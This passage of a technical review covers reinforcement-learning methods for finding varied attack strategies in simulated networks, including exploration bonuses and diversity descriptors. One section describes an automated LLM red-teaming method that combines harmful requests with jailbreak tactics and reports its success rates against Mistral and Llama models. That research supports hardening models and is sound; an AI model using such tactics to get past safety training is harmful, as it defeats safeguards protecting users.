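The two figures in the paper's abstract, up to 10³⁶ actions and improvements of up to 66 percent, come from different tasks. The 10³⁶ actions come from an inventory problem, where DGRL did 9 percent better than Dynamic Neighborhood Construction, an earlier method that changes one number at a time. The 66 percent comes from a maze with 17¹⁰ actions, about two trillion, in which the numbers assigned to the basic movements were shuffled. DGRL's median score there was 9.29, compared with 5.59 for the earlier method.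 When the movements were numbered in their natural order, the two methods tied.

None of these tasks involved attacking a network, where distance between actions is hard to define because machine 7 isn't necessarily anything like machine 8. Tran and colleagues rejected embeddings partly because of this problem, as penetration-testing actions can have very different effects. The shuffled maze suggests that DGRL can cope with some disorder, but its guarantee of local improvement assumes that nearby actions have similar values. If an action works but all its neighbours fail, the actor has nothing to guide it there. The trained policy also depends on how the actions are numbered. When Hoppe and colleagues shuffled the movements after training, every method they tested failed, so a policy trained on a network may also fail when the addresses change.

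Averaging also makes it hard to find two strategies. If two equally good actions lie at 2 and 8, their average is 5, which may be useless. If the critic rates one of them slightly higher, that action gets nearly all the weight. Hoppe and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 in estimated value gives the higher-rated action about 150 times the weight of the other. In both cases the actor proposes one action per state, so the agent searches only one neighbourhood.

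### Letting a language model propose actions

A language model can use what it has learned from text to shorten the list of actions. It reads a description of the state and proposes, say, ten actions, and the policy chooses among them. Palmer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, called a slate, in which a program recommends firewall changes to a human administrator. In their formal version, the chooser may also pick something not on the slate.

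That freedom is important in a search for unknown weaknesses, because the model tends to leave out actions that seem implausible. If an attack needs five actions that each appear on only one list in ten, all five will be available when needed in one attempt out of 100,000. If one of them never appears, the agent can't find the attack. If the agent instead ignores the model at every tenth step and picks at random from the 430 actions that the mask allows, it tries each of them about once every 4,300 steps. The mask is still useful for the model's proposals, since some may be invalid.

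### Adaptive Instruction Composition

When the target is a language model, an action can be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead search a list of harmful requests ("queries") and tactics for getting a model to answer them. An earlier project, WildTeaming, had collected 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics. A program fills a template with a query and one or more tactics, and an attacking language model turns the result into a message. They aim to collect the target's failures so that its developers can train it to resist them.

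One query and two tactics can combine in over 8 trillion ways. The reported experiments used either one tactic (about 670 million combinations) or three (about 10¹⁷). WildTeaming combined queries and tactics at random. Zymet and colleagues added a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode is a single choice.

A sentence encoder first turns each text into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, and a further step reduces these to ten. A query and one tactic together make 20 numbers, the input to a network with only 2,201 weights. Each trial then goes as follows:

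1. The program draws 500 random combinations.
2. The network predicts the reward μ of each one and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. The program draws a random score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and picks the highest. This is called Thompson sampling.
4. The attacking model writes a message, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the attack succeeded.
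5. The network learns from the result. If the attack succeeded, the program removes that exact combination from future trials.

The last rule forces the network to apply what it has learned to similar combinations. The variance is

σ² = λ · gᵀ U⁻¹ g,

where g measures how the prediction responds to each weight, and U starts at λ times the identity matrix and grows with every trial. The variance therefore shrinks for combinations that resemble those already tried. The setting λ controls how quickly this happens. In a simplified version with a single weight and g equal to 1, the variance after n trials is λ / (λ + n). After 99 trials, the standard deviation is 0.1 if λ is 1, and about 0.01 if λ is 0.01. A combination with a predicted success rate of 30 percent then beats one with 40 percent about a quarter of the time in the first case, and practically never in the second.

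Each run had 10,000 trials, or 0.0015 percent of the combinations with one tactic. In the one-tactic results below, similarity measures how close the successful attacks are in meaning, so a higher number means less variety.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Distinct queries that succeeded | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | λ = 1 | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.270 |
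| Mistral-7B | λ = 0.1 | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-70B | λ = 1 | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-70B | λ = 0.01 | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | λ = 1 | 24.7% | 2,240 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | λ = 0.01 | 55.8% | 1,900 | 0.353 |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the system more than doubled the success rate of random combination against all three models, which is true only at low settings of λ. With λ at 1, the system improved on the random success rate by 35 to 77 percent, but the attacks were about as varied as random ones and more distinct queries succeeded.

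The low settings narrowed the search. Against Llama-3-70B, 4,500 successes came from 1,052 distinct queries, so each appeared about four times on average. The rule against repeats doesn't prevent this, because the same query can be reused with a different tactic. Against Mistral-7B, similarity rose from 0.258 among the first 500 successes to 0.417 at the end, but hardly changed with λ at 1. Tactics narrowed much less than queries. The low settings are still suitable for quickly finding where a model is weakest, but they are a poor choice for a broad survey.

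The smallest searchable action space isn't always the best one, because a larger one gave more variety. With three tactics and λ at 0.01, the system had fewer successes against Llama-3.3-70B than with one tactic (3,711 versus 5,579), but those successes came from 2,725 distinct queries instead of 1,900, and the queries were less alike.

Training was faster and more successful with an encoder trained to place texts of similar meaning close together than with BERT, an older language model without that training. Embeddings with ten numbers per text also worked better than those with 50. What the network learned about one target was partly useful against another. After training on Mistral-7B, it succeeded against Llama-3-70B in 18.4 percent of trials with λ at 1 and 25.4 percent with λ at the low setting, compared with 8.8 percent for random combination.

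Zymet and colleagues also report success on 100 percent of the 400 test requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, against Mistral-7B, and 93.4 percent against Llama-3-70B. The system had up to 150 attempts at each request, after 10,000 training trials. An attack that works 3 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of working at least once in 150 attempts, so these success rates are a poor measure of how reliable or varied the attacks are.

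All three targets are older open models, and the judging model can make mistakes. The method also can't recommend a tactic outside its collection. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods that invent their own tactics remain valuable for this reason.

### Choosing a method and checking it

A mask is the obvious first step, because it combines with every other method and loses no attacks if it blocks only actions the simulator would reject. The next choice depends on the largest number of actions that remain available at any point in an attack. In the 500-machine network, an agent that controls 20 of the 100 machines it knows about, across ten subnets, has 20 × (99 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 3) = 4,220 available actions. A single DQN-type agent failed with about that many, so it would need another method as well, but not one built for 10³⁶ actions.

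If the actions have natural parts, as they do here, choosing the parts in turn is probably best, since it can represent any mixture of strategies. Splitting the action's number makes sense mainly when the simulator provides only a number for each action. An embedding suits actions whose similarity can be measured, such as quantities, or texts that an encoder can arrange by meaning. If the actions are free text, a language model has to write them, and the kinds of text it tends to write will limit the search.

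A reduced action space can lose a strategy without affecting the agent's score, so it is worth testing with a known strategy. For example, a tester can record the actions of the five-action route through the administrator's computer in the original simulator, translate them into the reduced form and run them again. With a mask, each action must have a probability above zero when the route needs it. If the method splits actions, the parts must combine into the original action. With an embedding, the action must be among the candidates when the actor proposes a point very close to it. With a language model, the action should appear at least once in, say, 100 lists of proposals. If actions can fail by chance, the tester has to run the replay many times to check whether the route works as often as before.

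A route that passes may still be too hard to find. If the untrained policy gives each of the route's five actions a probability of 1 in 50, it will complete the route about once in 312 million attempts. If two routes are known, one can also train the policy to imitate both equally often. If it keeps producing failed mixtures of the two, as a policy with independent heads would, it can represent either route alone but not both.

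Someone who did not design the reduction should supply the known routes, because the designer has presumably made sure that the reduced action space allows the ones they had in mind.

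## Choosing how the agent explores

Even with a well-chosen action space, an agent that acts at random may never reach the payroll server, and one that has reached it may never look for another way in. Most exploration methods deal with this by adding an exploration bonus to the reward. The agent then trains on

r = rᵉ + β · rⁱ,

where rᵉ is the simulator's own reward, rⁱ the bonus, and β the weight of the bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this form, as does most work on the subject. The methods differ in how they measure novelty and in what they store to do so.

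### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. It uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state.

Take the office network with γ at 0.9 and β at 1, and suppose for now that the agent knows both routes and can add up in advance what each will pay. The file-server route passes through two states before the payroll server, and the administrator route through four. To keep the sums short, the payroll server itself carries no bonus. The nth trip through the file server is then worth

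8.1 + (1 + 0.9)/√n = 8.1 + 1.9/√n,

and the mth trip through the administrator's computer is worth

6.561 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/√m = 6.561 + 3.439/√m.

Both routes are worth 10 on the first trip. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by choosing the file server and afterwards always takes the route worth more.

| Episode | File-server route | Administrator route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | File server |
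| 2 | 9.44 | 10.00 | Administrator |
| 3 | 9.44 | 8.99 | File server |
| 6 | 8.95 | 8.99 | Administrator |
| 21 | 8.54 | 8.55 | Administrator |
| 114 | 8.2803 | 8.2805 | Administrator |
| 115 and later | above 8.1 | 8.099 | File server |

In the episodes missing from the table, the agent takes the file server. It therefore tries the second route four times in 114 episodes and then never again, which is enough to discover the route but not to keep it in use. The number of tries grows with the square of β, so the agent tries the route 19 times when β is 2 and never when β is below about 0.45.

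The example overstates the bonus's effect, because a real agent can't add up bonuses in a part of the network it has never seen. Suppose the agent expects only the bonus for the first unfamiliar step. With β at 1, that step is worth 1, compared with more than 8.1 for the file server, so the agent stays with the file server permanently. With β at 10, the step becomes the better choice in episode 101. A bonus therefore has the most influence before the first success, when there is no real reward to outweigh it.

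The result also depends on what the state records. If the office has ten printers and the state records whether the agent has scanned each one, every stage of an attack corresponds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, so the agent can keep collecting bonuses by scanning printers.

### When no state comes up twice

On a large network, or with images as input, the agent rarely meets exactly the same state again, so nearly every count is zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which gives the probability of each state given everything the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model learns from the current visit and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N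 + 1)/(n + 1), with n now the total number of observations. Solving for N gives

N = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more visit raises a state's probability from 2 to 3 percent, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 2. If the visit raises it only to 2.1 percent, the pseudo-count is about 20. Similar states share their counts because a visit to one raises the model's probability for all of them.

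The pseudo-counts depend on the density model. In a test on the Atari game Freeway, they rose with the real counts but were only a fraction of their size, and the fraction differed between states. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists conditions the model must meet. One is that seeing a state must never lower its probability, since the formula would then give a negative count. Another is that the model must learn more slowly as training goes on.

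### Prediction errors and noise

A second family of bonuses pays for surprise. The best known is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, from 2017. An encoder φ turns each state into a short list of numbers. One network looks at two successive encodings and guesses which action the agent took, and this task trains the encoder to keep only what the agent's actions affect. Another network, f, predicts the next encoding from the present one and the action. The bonus is its squared error,

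rⁱ = ‖ f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖².

What ICM remembers is in the weights of f. Transitions that the agent has made many times become predictable and stop paying.

Some transitions never become predictable, however. The standard example is a television showing static, which an agent rewarded for prediction error would watch forever. In a simulated network, an exploit that works half the time causes the same problem. The best forecast of its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every attempt. ICM's encoder filters out background traffic, but it probably doesn't filter out the exploit's outcome, because a success is a good clue to which action the agent took.

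*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports the effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict which room it would be in after the next step.

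Their own method, random network distillation (RND), gives the predictor a question that always has a definite answer. A second network g has random weights that never change. The predictor ĝ learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent meets, and the bonus is

rⁱ = ‖ ĝ(s′) − g(s′) ‖².

The unreliable exploit leads to one of two observations. The agent can't predict which it will get, but both soon become familiar and their bonuses fade. It's hard to say how quickly they fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) splits the bonus of a method that generalizes RND into a part proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and a part that measures how far the predictor is from fully trained. RND is the special case without the first part, so its bonus depends on how the predictor learns and is not equivalent to a visit count.

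RND still fails when the noise is in the observation. In a test maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, an RND agent learned to avoid the walls, but it could get unlimited novelty reward by stepping back and forth between two squares. A timestamp in a network log could have the same effect.

Another way to handle noise is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error, because random noise never gets easier to predict. Burda and colleagues thought this would take too much computation at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* revisits the idea, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related argument that a bonus should distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from randomness in the environment, and should fade once the agent understands its surroundings.

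### Novelty that returns with each episode

A bonus that fades with repeated visits to a state can fade before the agent has finished exploring from that state. Suppose the agent has been on the administrator's computer a hundred times and has not yet found the rare action that leads onwards. The bonus for being there has dropped to a tenth of its initial value, so the agent has little incentive to return and keep trying.

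Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined two kinds of novelty to prevent this. A memory that starts empty in each episode stores an encoding of every observation so far, from an encoder trained in the same way as ICM's. The episodic bonus is

r_ep = 1 / ( √(ΣK) + c ),

where K is close to 1 for a stored encoding that nearly matches the present one and close to 0 for a distant one, the sum covers the nearest few, and c is a small constant. Four near-matches give a bonus of about 1/2. The full bonus is

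rⁱ = r_ep · min( max(α, 1), 5 ),

with α a measure of lifetime novelty taken from RND. A state that the agent has seen in a thousand earlier episodes still pays the whole episodic bonus the first time it appears in a new one, and a state that is new altogether can pay up to five times as much.

Because this bonus never disappears, an agent trained on it would keep exploring instead of concentrating on collecting the reward. Badia and colleagues therefore trained 32 policies in one network, with the bonus weight β ranging from 0 to 0.3, and measured scores using the policy with β = 0. On Pong, a game with frequent rewards, the underlying agent scored 20.9 without a bonus, −9.4 with only one exploring policy, and 19.6 with all 32 policies.

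In the maze with changing colours, the agent followed each branch to its end before turning back. But its encoder compares only two successive observations, so it can miss an action whose effect appears several steps later. Badia and colleagues note this limitation, which could matter on a network, where an intruder may prepare something long before using it.

### Spreading visits, and letting estimates disagree

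One can also ask for an even spread of visits directly. If d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, the quantity to maximise is the entropy

H(d) = − Σ d(s) · log d(s).

The entropy bonus used against collapse measures variety in the agent's actions, while state entropy measures variety in the states it visits. An agent can choose evenly among 300 actions and still remain on its first machine, because most of the actions fail. For large state spaces, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) describes RE3, which estimates state entropy from a sample of encoded states and turns the estimate into a reward. States far from their neighbours contribute more to such estimates. RE3 stores only a batch of recent states.

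State entropy treats all states as equally worth visiting. The two office routes have eight states between them, including the start and the payroll server, so an agent that divides its time among them can reach at most 3 bits of entropy. An agent that spreads its time across the 1,024 printer states can reach 10 bits.

Bootstrapped DQN (2016) explores without a bonus. It keeps several value estimates, say ten, and trains each on a different random part of the same experience, so the estimates differ mainly where data are scarce. At the start of each episode it picks one estimate, Q_k, at random and takes the action with the highest Q_k(s, a) until the episode ends. If one of the ten overrates the administrator route, the agent carries out all five actions in about one episode out of ten, whereas DQN's single random actions would almost never produce the full sequence. Once there is enough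 data for all ten to value the administrator route at 6.6 and the file server route at 8.1, the agent chooses the file server whichever estimate it picks. Before any reward has appeared, the estimates differ only because of their random starting weights.

A related bonus rewards disagreement among several predictors of the next state. *CIG* (2026) defines it as the variance of the predictions, averaged over the numbers in the encoding. This bonus works well for the unreliable exploit because the predictors all learn to output 0.5, so their variance falls to zero while their squared error stays at 0.25.

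### Returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes most failures of exploration to two problems. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising place. It may get halfway along the administrator route, use up the bonuses there, and then spend a while exploring around the file server. The second half of the administrator route would still earn bonuses, but the agent has no incentive to go back because the first half no longer earns any. In derailment, the agent heads for the right place but its own random actions throw it off course. If it acts at random 5 percent of the time and any random action ends the attempt, it completes a 20-step journey only 36 percent of the time.

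Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and goes back to them:

1. Choose a stored state, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the simulator to that state.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Sort every state met on the way into a cell, which groups similar states.
5. Store any new cell with the actions that led to it, and replace an old entry if the new path scores higher or is shorter.

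This search needed 1,500 tries instead of trillions in the earlier five-action example. However, the stored paths are only recordings and may have worked by luck. If a path contains five actions that each succeed half the time, a replay works once in 32 attempts. A second phase therefore uses the recordings as demonstrations to train an ordinary policy with the randomness switched on. If the simulator can't be restored to a saved state, a policy trained to reach given cells can take the agent back instead. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested this variant.

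The definition of a cell affects how many distinct strategies the search keeps. If a cell records only the last machine the agent took over, the payroll server has one cell, and the three-action path overwrites the five-action one. If a cell records every machine under the agent's control, the two paths end in different cells and the search keeps both.

The best evidence for returning comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. PPO received no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a count bonus, although it trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase. That agent counted the same cells that Go-Explore used, so the state description can't explain the difference between them. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which Ecoffet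 and colleagues attribute to derailment.

### The Atari results

Researchers developed most of these methods on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, where ordinary agents scored little or nothing. The scores below are averages from 2016 to 2020.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 100 | not given | *Go-Explore* (2019) |
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |
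| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | not given | Burda and colleagues |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | Burda and colleagues |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 8,400 | Badia and colleagues |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | Burda and colleagues |

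The methods in the table had very different amounts of training and outside help. One run with pseudo-counts reached 6,600 points within 100 million frames, while most of the RND experiments used about 2 billion frames and Never Give Up used 35 billion. Go-Explore could restore the emulator while it explored, and in the last version its cells recorded the room, the position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys. This change to the cells alone multiplied the score by about 40 in one game and 15 in the other, which suggests that a good state description can improve scores as much as a better method.

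Bootstrapped DQN scored 100, which is lower than PPO's score without any exploration method. *Go-Explore*, the first report on the method of that name, suggests that detachment is a large part of the reason. Bootstrapped DQN's estimates commit the agent to a plan for an episode, but the method keeps no record of the states that earlier plans reached.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons have no single winner. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compares four kinds of bonus added to PPO in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. Each condition had five runs of 40 million frames. When the agent saw a compact code for each square, plain visit counts reached the best return with the least training, and ICM came second. Counts and ICM both failed on most tasks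 when the agent saw images of the squares instead. A simple reward for varied actions did slightly better on two of those tasks, presumably because it doesn't depend on recognising states.

*ARM-FM* (2025) tested three bonuses on MiniGrid's key-and-door tasks and found that ICM did better than both RND and ensemble disagreement. Despite its success on Atari, RND may therefore not be the best choice in a small symbolic world, which is closer to a network simulator. Even on Atari, pseudo-counts, RND and ICM may do no better than DQN's occasional random actions, according to a study by Taiga and others that Kayal and colleagues cite.

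Kayal and colleagues also review work on whether to measure novelty within each episode or over the agent's lifetime. In one study, episodic bonuses worked better when successive environments had little in common, and lifetime bonuses worked better when they shared more. This suggests using lifetime bonuses for an agent that trains on one fixed network and episodic bonuses for one that gets a new network every episode. An agent that already receives frequent rewards may need neither. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) found that bonuses can hinder learning in that case, which agrees with the Pong result.

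In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show that more training sometimes can't fix the remaining faults, because the fault is in what the bonus rewards. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once at an unknown time or never. At startup, the agent chooses between an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark, and a mode in which the display keeps showing random digits. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection is better for learning, because an agent that knows how the digits are generated can simulate them but can't work out on its own whether the alarm will ring. Yet a pseudo-count bonus over 64 or more steps favours the digits, and so does a reward for unpredictable observations. In a separate three-state example, the policy that maximises the entropy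 of visited states also passes up the informative choice.

An agent rewarded for information gained about the world does choose inspection when later rewards count for less. But the best policy depends on exactly how the reward measures learning. In another example, an agent can learn four facts at once or three of them one at a time. With rewards for information gain, the best policy is to learn the four. With two rewards for how far the agent's beliefs move, it is to learn the three, because several small movements add up to more than one large one. All these proofs are about the best possible policy for each reward, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real training runs.

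### Language models as guides

A language model can also influence where the agent explores. *LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song et al., 2025) calls a model twice after each episode. In the first call, the model receives a description of the game, 100 sampled actions and the total reward, and returns a summary and suggestions. In the second, it turns these into a probability for each action. DQN then draws its random actions in the next episode from those probabilities instead of uniformly. With GPT-4o mini, the mean score on 15 Atari games rose by 37 percent and the median by 14 percent, over three runs per game.

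Hao and colleagues chose games in which plain DQN already learns steadily, so their result is weak evidence about hard cases. The method also changes only which random actions the agent takes. Suppose DQN acts at random 10 percent of the time on a network with 300 actions, and the language model narrows the random choice to 20 plausible actions that include all five the attack needs. The chance of randomly taking a given one of those five at each step rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 200. The five-action attack then takes about 3 × 10¹¹ attempts instead of 2 × 10¹⁷, which is still far too many. The agent scored lower with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o mini in all three games where they compared the two. They speculate that GPT-4o concentrated on particular actions and left too little to chance.

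Any method that concentrates exploration on what looks good raises a similar worry. *PrefPoE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy head that favours actions with a high advantage, and multiplies its probabilities by those of the main policy. On a simulated running robot, this raised PPO's score from 1,276 to 5,375 with less random exploration. That is an improvement when the goal is to reach one good solution quickly, but an agent with two routes to learn would presumably settle on the leading one even sooner, though neither paper counts how many strategies its agents find.

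### States and strategies

Nearly all of these methods try to get the agent into unfamiliar states, but the goal here is to find different strategies. Visiting many states is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can visit nearly every room of the first level and still not learn the strategy needed to finish it. The level has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for those doors by leaving two easier ones shut, even though opening the easier ones would earn an immediate reward. The best RND agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 of the 24 rooms, but it saved keys only rarely and by accident.

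An agent can also find several attacks while visiting only a few states. Suppose it can take over the office's file server either through a software flaw or with a reused password. Both actions lead to the same state, and the attack continues in the same way. The office needs to know about both attacks, since fixing the flaw leaves the password in place. A bonus for new states gives no reward for the second attack once the first has made the state familiar. A bonus based on counts of state-action pairs, as in some older methods, would reward it.

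An agent has to reach the states that a strategy passes through, so a search confined to one part of the network will miss strategies elsewhere. Go-Explore's robot arm results are encouraging, because the arm threw the object onto the shelf in some successful runs and set it down gently in others. But the share of states visited doesn't measure how many strategies the agent has found. In Kayal and colleagues' tests, a method that rewards differences between policies often visited the most states but generally earned the lowest return. *SuS* (2026) argues that exploration should take account of changes in behaviour as well as new states.

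After a bonus fades, the policy can still narrow to one route. An archive helps here because it keeps runs even after the policy stops using them.

For attack search, the choice of method therefore depends first on whether the simulator can save and restore its state. Developers can often add this feature, since a simulated network is software. If the simulator has it, Go-Explore seems the natural choice, with one cell for each set of machines the agent controls. The 13 machines in the CybORG network allow at most 8,192 such sets, but a hundred machines allow about 10³⁰, so the cells would have to be coarser. If the simulator can't restore its state, visit counts are a sensible start when the state description is short, and RND is a sensible start when it's long.

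| Method | What it needs from the simulator | Cost | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | A short state description, with states that recur | A table lookup per step | Small networks with few irrelevant details |
| Pseudo-counts | Observations that a density model can learn | A density model, updated at every step | Large state spaces in which similar states deserve similar counts |
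| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Observations and actions | An encoder and two prediction networks | Actions with predictable results |
| Random network distillation | Observations without built-in noise | One fixed network and one trained one | Large state spaces and unreliable actions |
| Never Give Up | Observations and actions, in separate episodes | A memory search per step, many policies, very long training | Networks that change between episodes, or frontiers that need many visits |
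| Entropy of visited states | A state description in which distances mean something | A comparison with many other states per step | Mapping a network before anyone has defined a reward |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Nothing beyond ordinary training | Several value estimates | Short action lists and rewards that are not too rare |
| Go-Explore | Resets, or a policy trained to return, and a rule for forming cells | An archive and a second training phase | Long attacks in a simulator that can restore its state |

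## Defining a different strategy and excluding those already found

The number of distinct strategies in a set of successful runs depends on the behaviour descriptor, the features used to compare the runs. The descriptor also affects which attacks the search finds, because a common way to look for new strategies is to stop rewarding attacks that resemble those already found.

### What to compare

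Robotics researchers often describe a run by its final state. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022), for example, the descriptor is the final position and velocity for a robot in a maze, and the last position of the gripper for a stacking robot. A final-state descriptor would not distinguish attacks on the office, since they all end at the payroll server. An attack can instead be described by its path (the machines in the order the agent took them over), the set of states the agent visited, or the techniques it used.

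In one run, the attacker gets into the file server through a software flaw and goes on to the payroll server. The table compares this run with three others. In one, the attacker scans the machines in a different order. In another, the attacker gets into the file server with a reused password, and in the last, the attacker goes through the administrator's computer.

| Descriptor | Different scanning order | Password instead of flaw | Administrator's computer |
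|---|---|---|---|
| Final machine | Same | Same | Same |
| Machines taken over | Same | Same | Different |
| Techniques used | Same | Different | Depends on the techniques |
| Technique used on each machine taken over | Same | Different | Different |
| Every action, in order | Different | Different | Different |

The fourth descriptor suits someone who wants to repair the network, because it separates only the runs that need different repairs.

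A descriptor that records every action is too fine. If the agent scans four printers during the three-action route, the scans can occur in any order and anywhere before the last action, which gives 6!/2! = 360 different sequences for a single strategy. Similarly, when the target is a language model, a descriptor that records the exact wording counts every paraphrase as a new attack. One that records only the topic of the request is too coarse, because it counts messages that use quite different tactics as the same attack. The final answer can also be too coarse. *MS-TTRL* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, notes that correct responses may reach the same answer by substantially different reasoning.

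Some descriptors, such as position, are numerical and also need a cut-off. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common solution, which is to divide the range of behaviour into a grid and treat everything in one cell as alike. Two nearly identical runs on either side of a grid line then count as different. Requiring a minimum distance between runs avoids this, but someone still has to choose that distance.

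General-purpose measures of diversity can be badly misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that StarCraft II policies that looked identical on screen scored 0.981 on one such measure, whose maximum is 1. A unit that attacks and then moves looks the same as one that moves and then attacks, but the probabilities of its actions differ at every step. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, had a similar problem in a football game when they first measured diversity by the entropy of the visited states. Four policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for four policies with distinct passing strategies, because the measure responded mostly to where the players stood when they shot.

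In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) named two kinds of mistake in judging whether candidates differ. They studied novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects candidates for new behaviour, regardless of how well they perform. Overdiscrimination means treating two candidates as different although their descendants have the same chances of success, so the search explores both unnecessarily. Aliasing means treating two candidates as the same, which is harmless if their prospects are equal, but otherwise the search may miss the better one.

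In the example, 16 candidates lie on a 4 × 4 grid. The best is in one corner, and the others do worse the further they are from it. The two neighbouring corners have equal prospects by symmetry, so on this account they should count as the same. This suits a search for only the best candidate. Here, the better test is whether two strategies need different repairs, because two routes into an office can be equally promising and still be different routes.

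A program can also learn the descriptor. AURORA, which *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* uses for comparison, trains a network to compress steps from the whole run into a few numbers and then reconstruct the steps from those numbers. The numbers are the descriptor. Nobody has to choose the descriptor by hand, but the network keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction, so it may leave out a very small part of a long run, such as one reused password.

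### Train, exclude and train again

Once there is a descriptor, the simplest way to get several strategies is to find them one at a time:

1. Train an agent until it stops improving.
2. Record its strategy in terms of the descriptor.
3. Stop rewarding runs that are similar to any recorded strategy.
4. Train a new agent with the changed reward, and repeat.

Steering a search away from solutions it has already found is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. Beasley, Bull and Martin (1993), in *A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization*, ran a genetic algorithm repeatedly and lowered the score around every solution already found. The idea was later used to test vehicles and games. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that a search for failures in self-driving cars kept converging on a single failure,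 and that rewarding dissimilar trajectories produced a more varied set. Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can (2021), in *Playtesting*, trained a model on the paths earlier agents had taken through a game, then used it to change the reward so that the next agent reached the same goal another way.

In the best case, finding twenty strategies takes twenty training runs, whereas restarting with new seeds would take 72 or more on average.

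A poor descriptor does more damage here than when sorting finished runs. If the descriptor is the set of machines taken over, then once an agent has used the software flaw on the file server, later agents get no reward for using the reused password there. If the descriptor is every action in order, the search could use 360 training runs on the file-server route. An overly fine descriptor is easy to notice because the results keep looking alike, whereas a wrongly excluded strategy never appears in the results. When training takes little compute, it therefore seems better to choose a descriptor that is too fine than one that is too coarse. One could also start with a coarse descriptor and, when it stops producing anything new, search again around each strategy with a finer one.

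Excluding old strategies doesn't help the agent reach new ones, so it still needs intermediate rewards or one of the exploration methods.

### RAID and the hockey goalkeeper

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (July 2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts used this approach on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers look for exploits, or ways of scoring that work far too often, against the program that controls the goalkeeper, and they have to test again whenever the game or the goalkeeper's behaviour changes. The method, RAID, was meant to save them some of this work.

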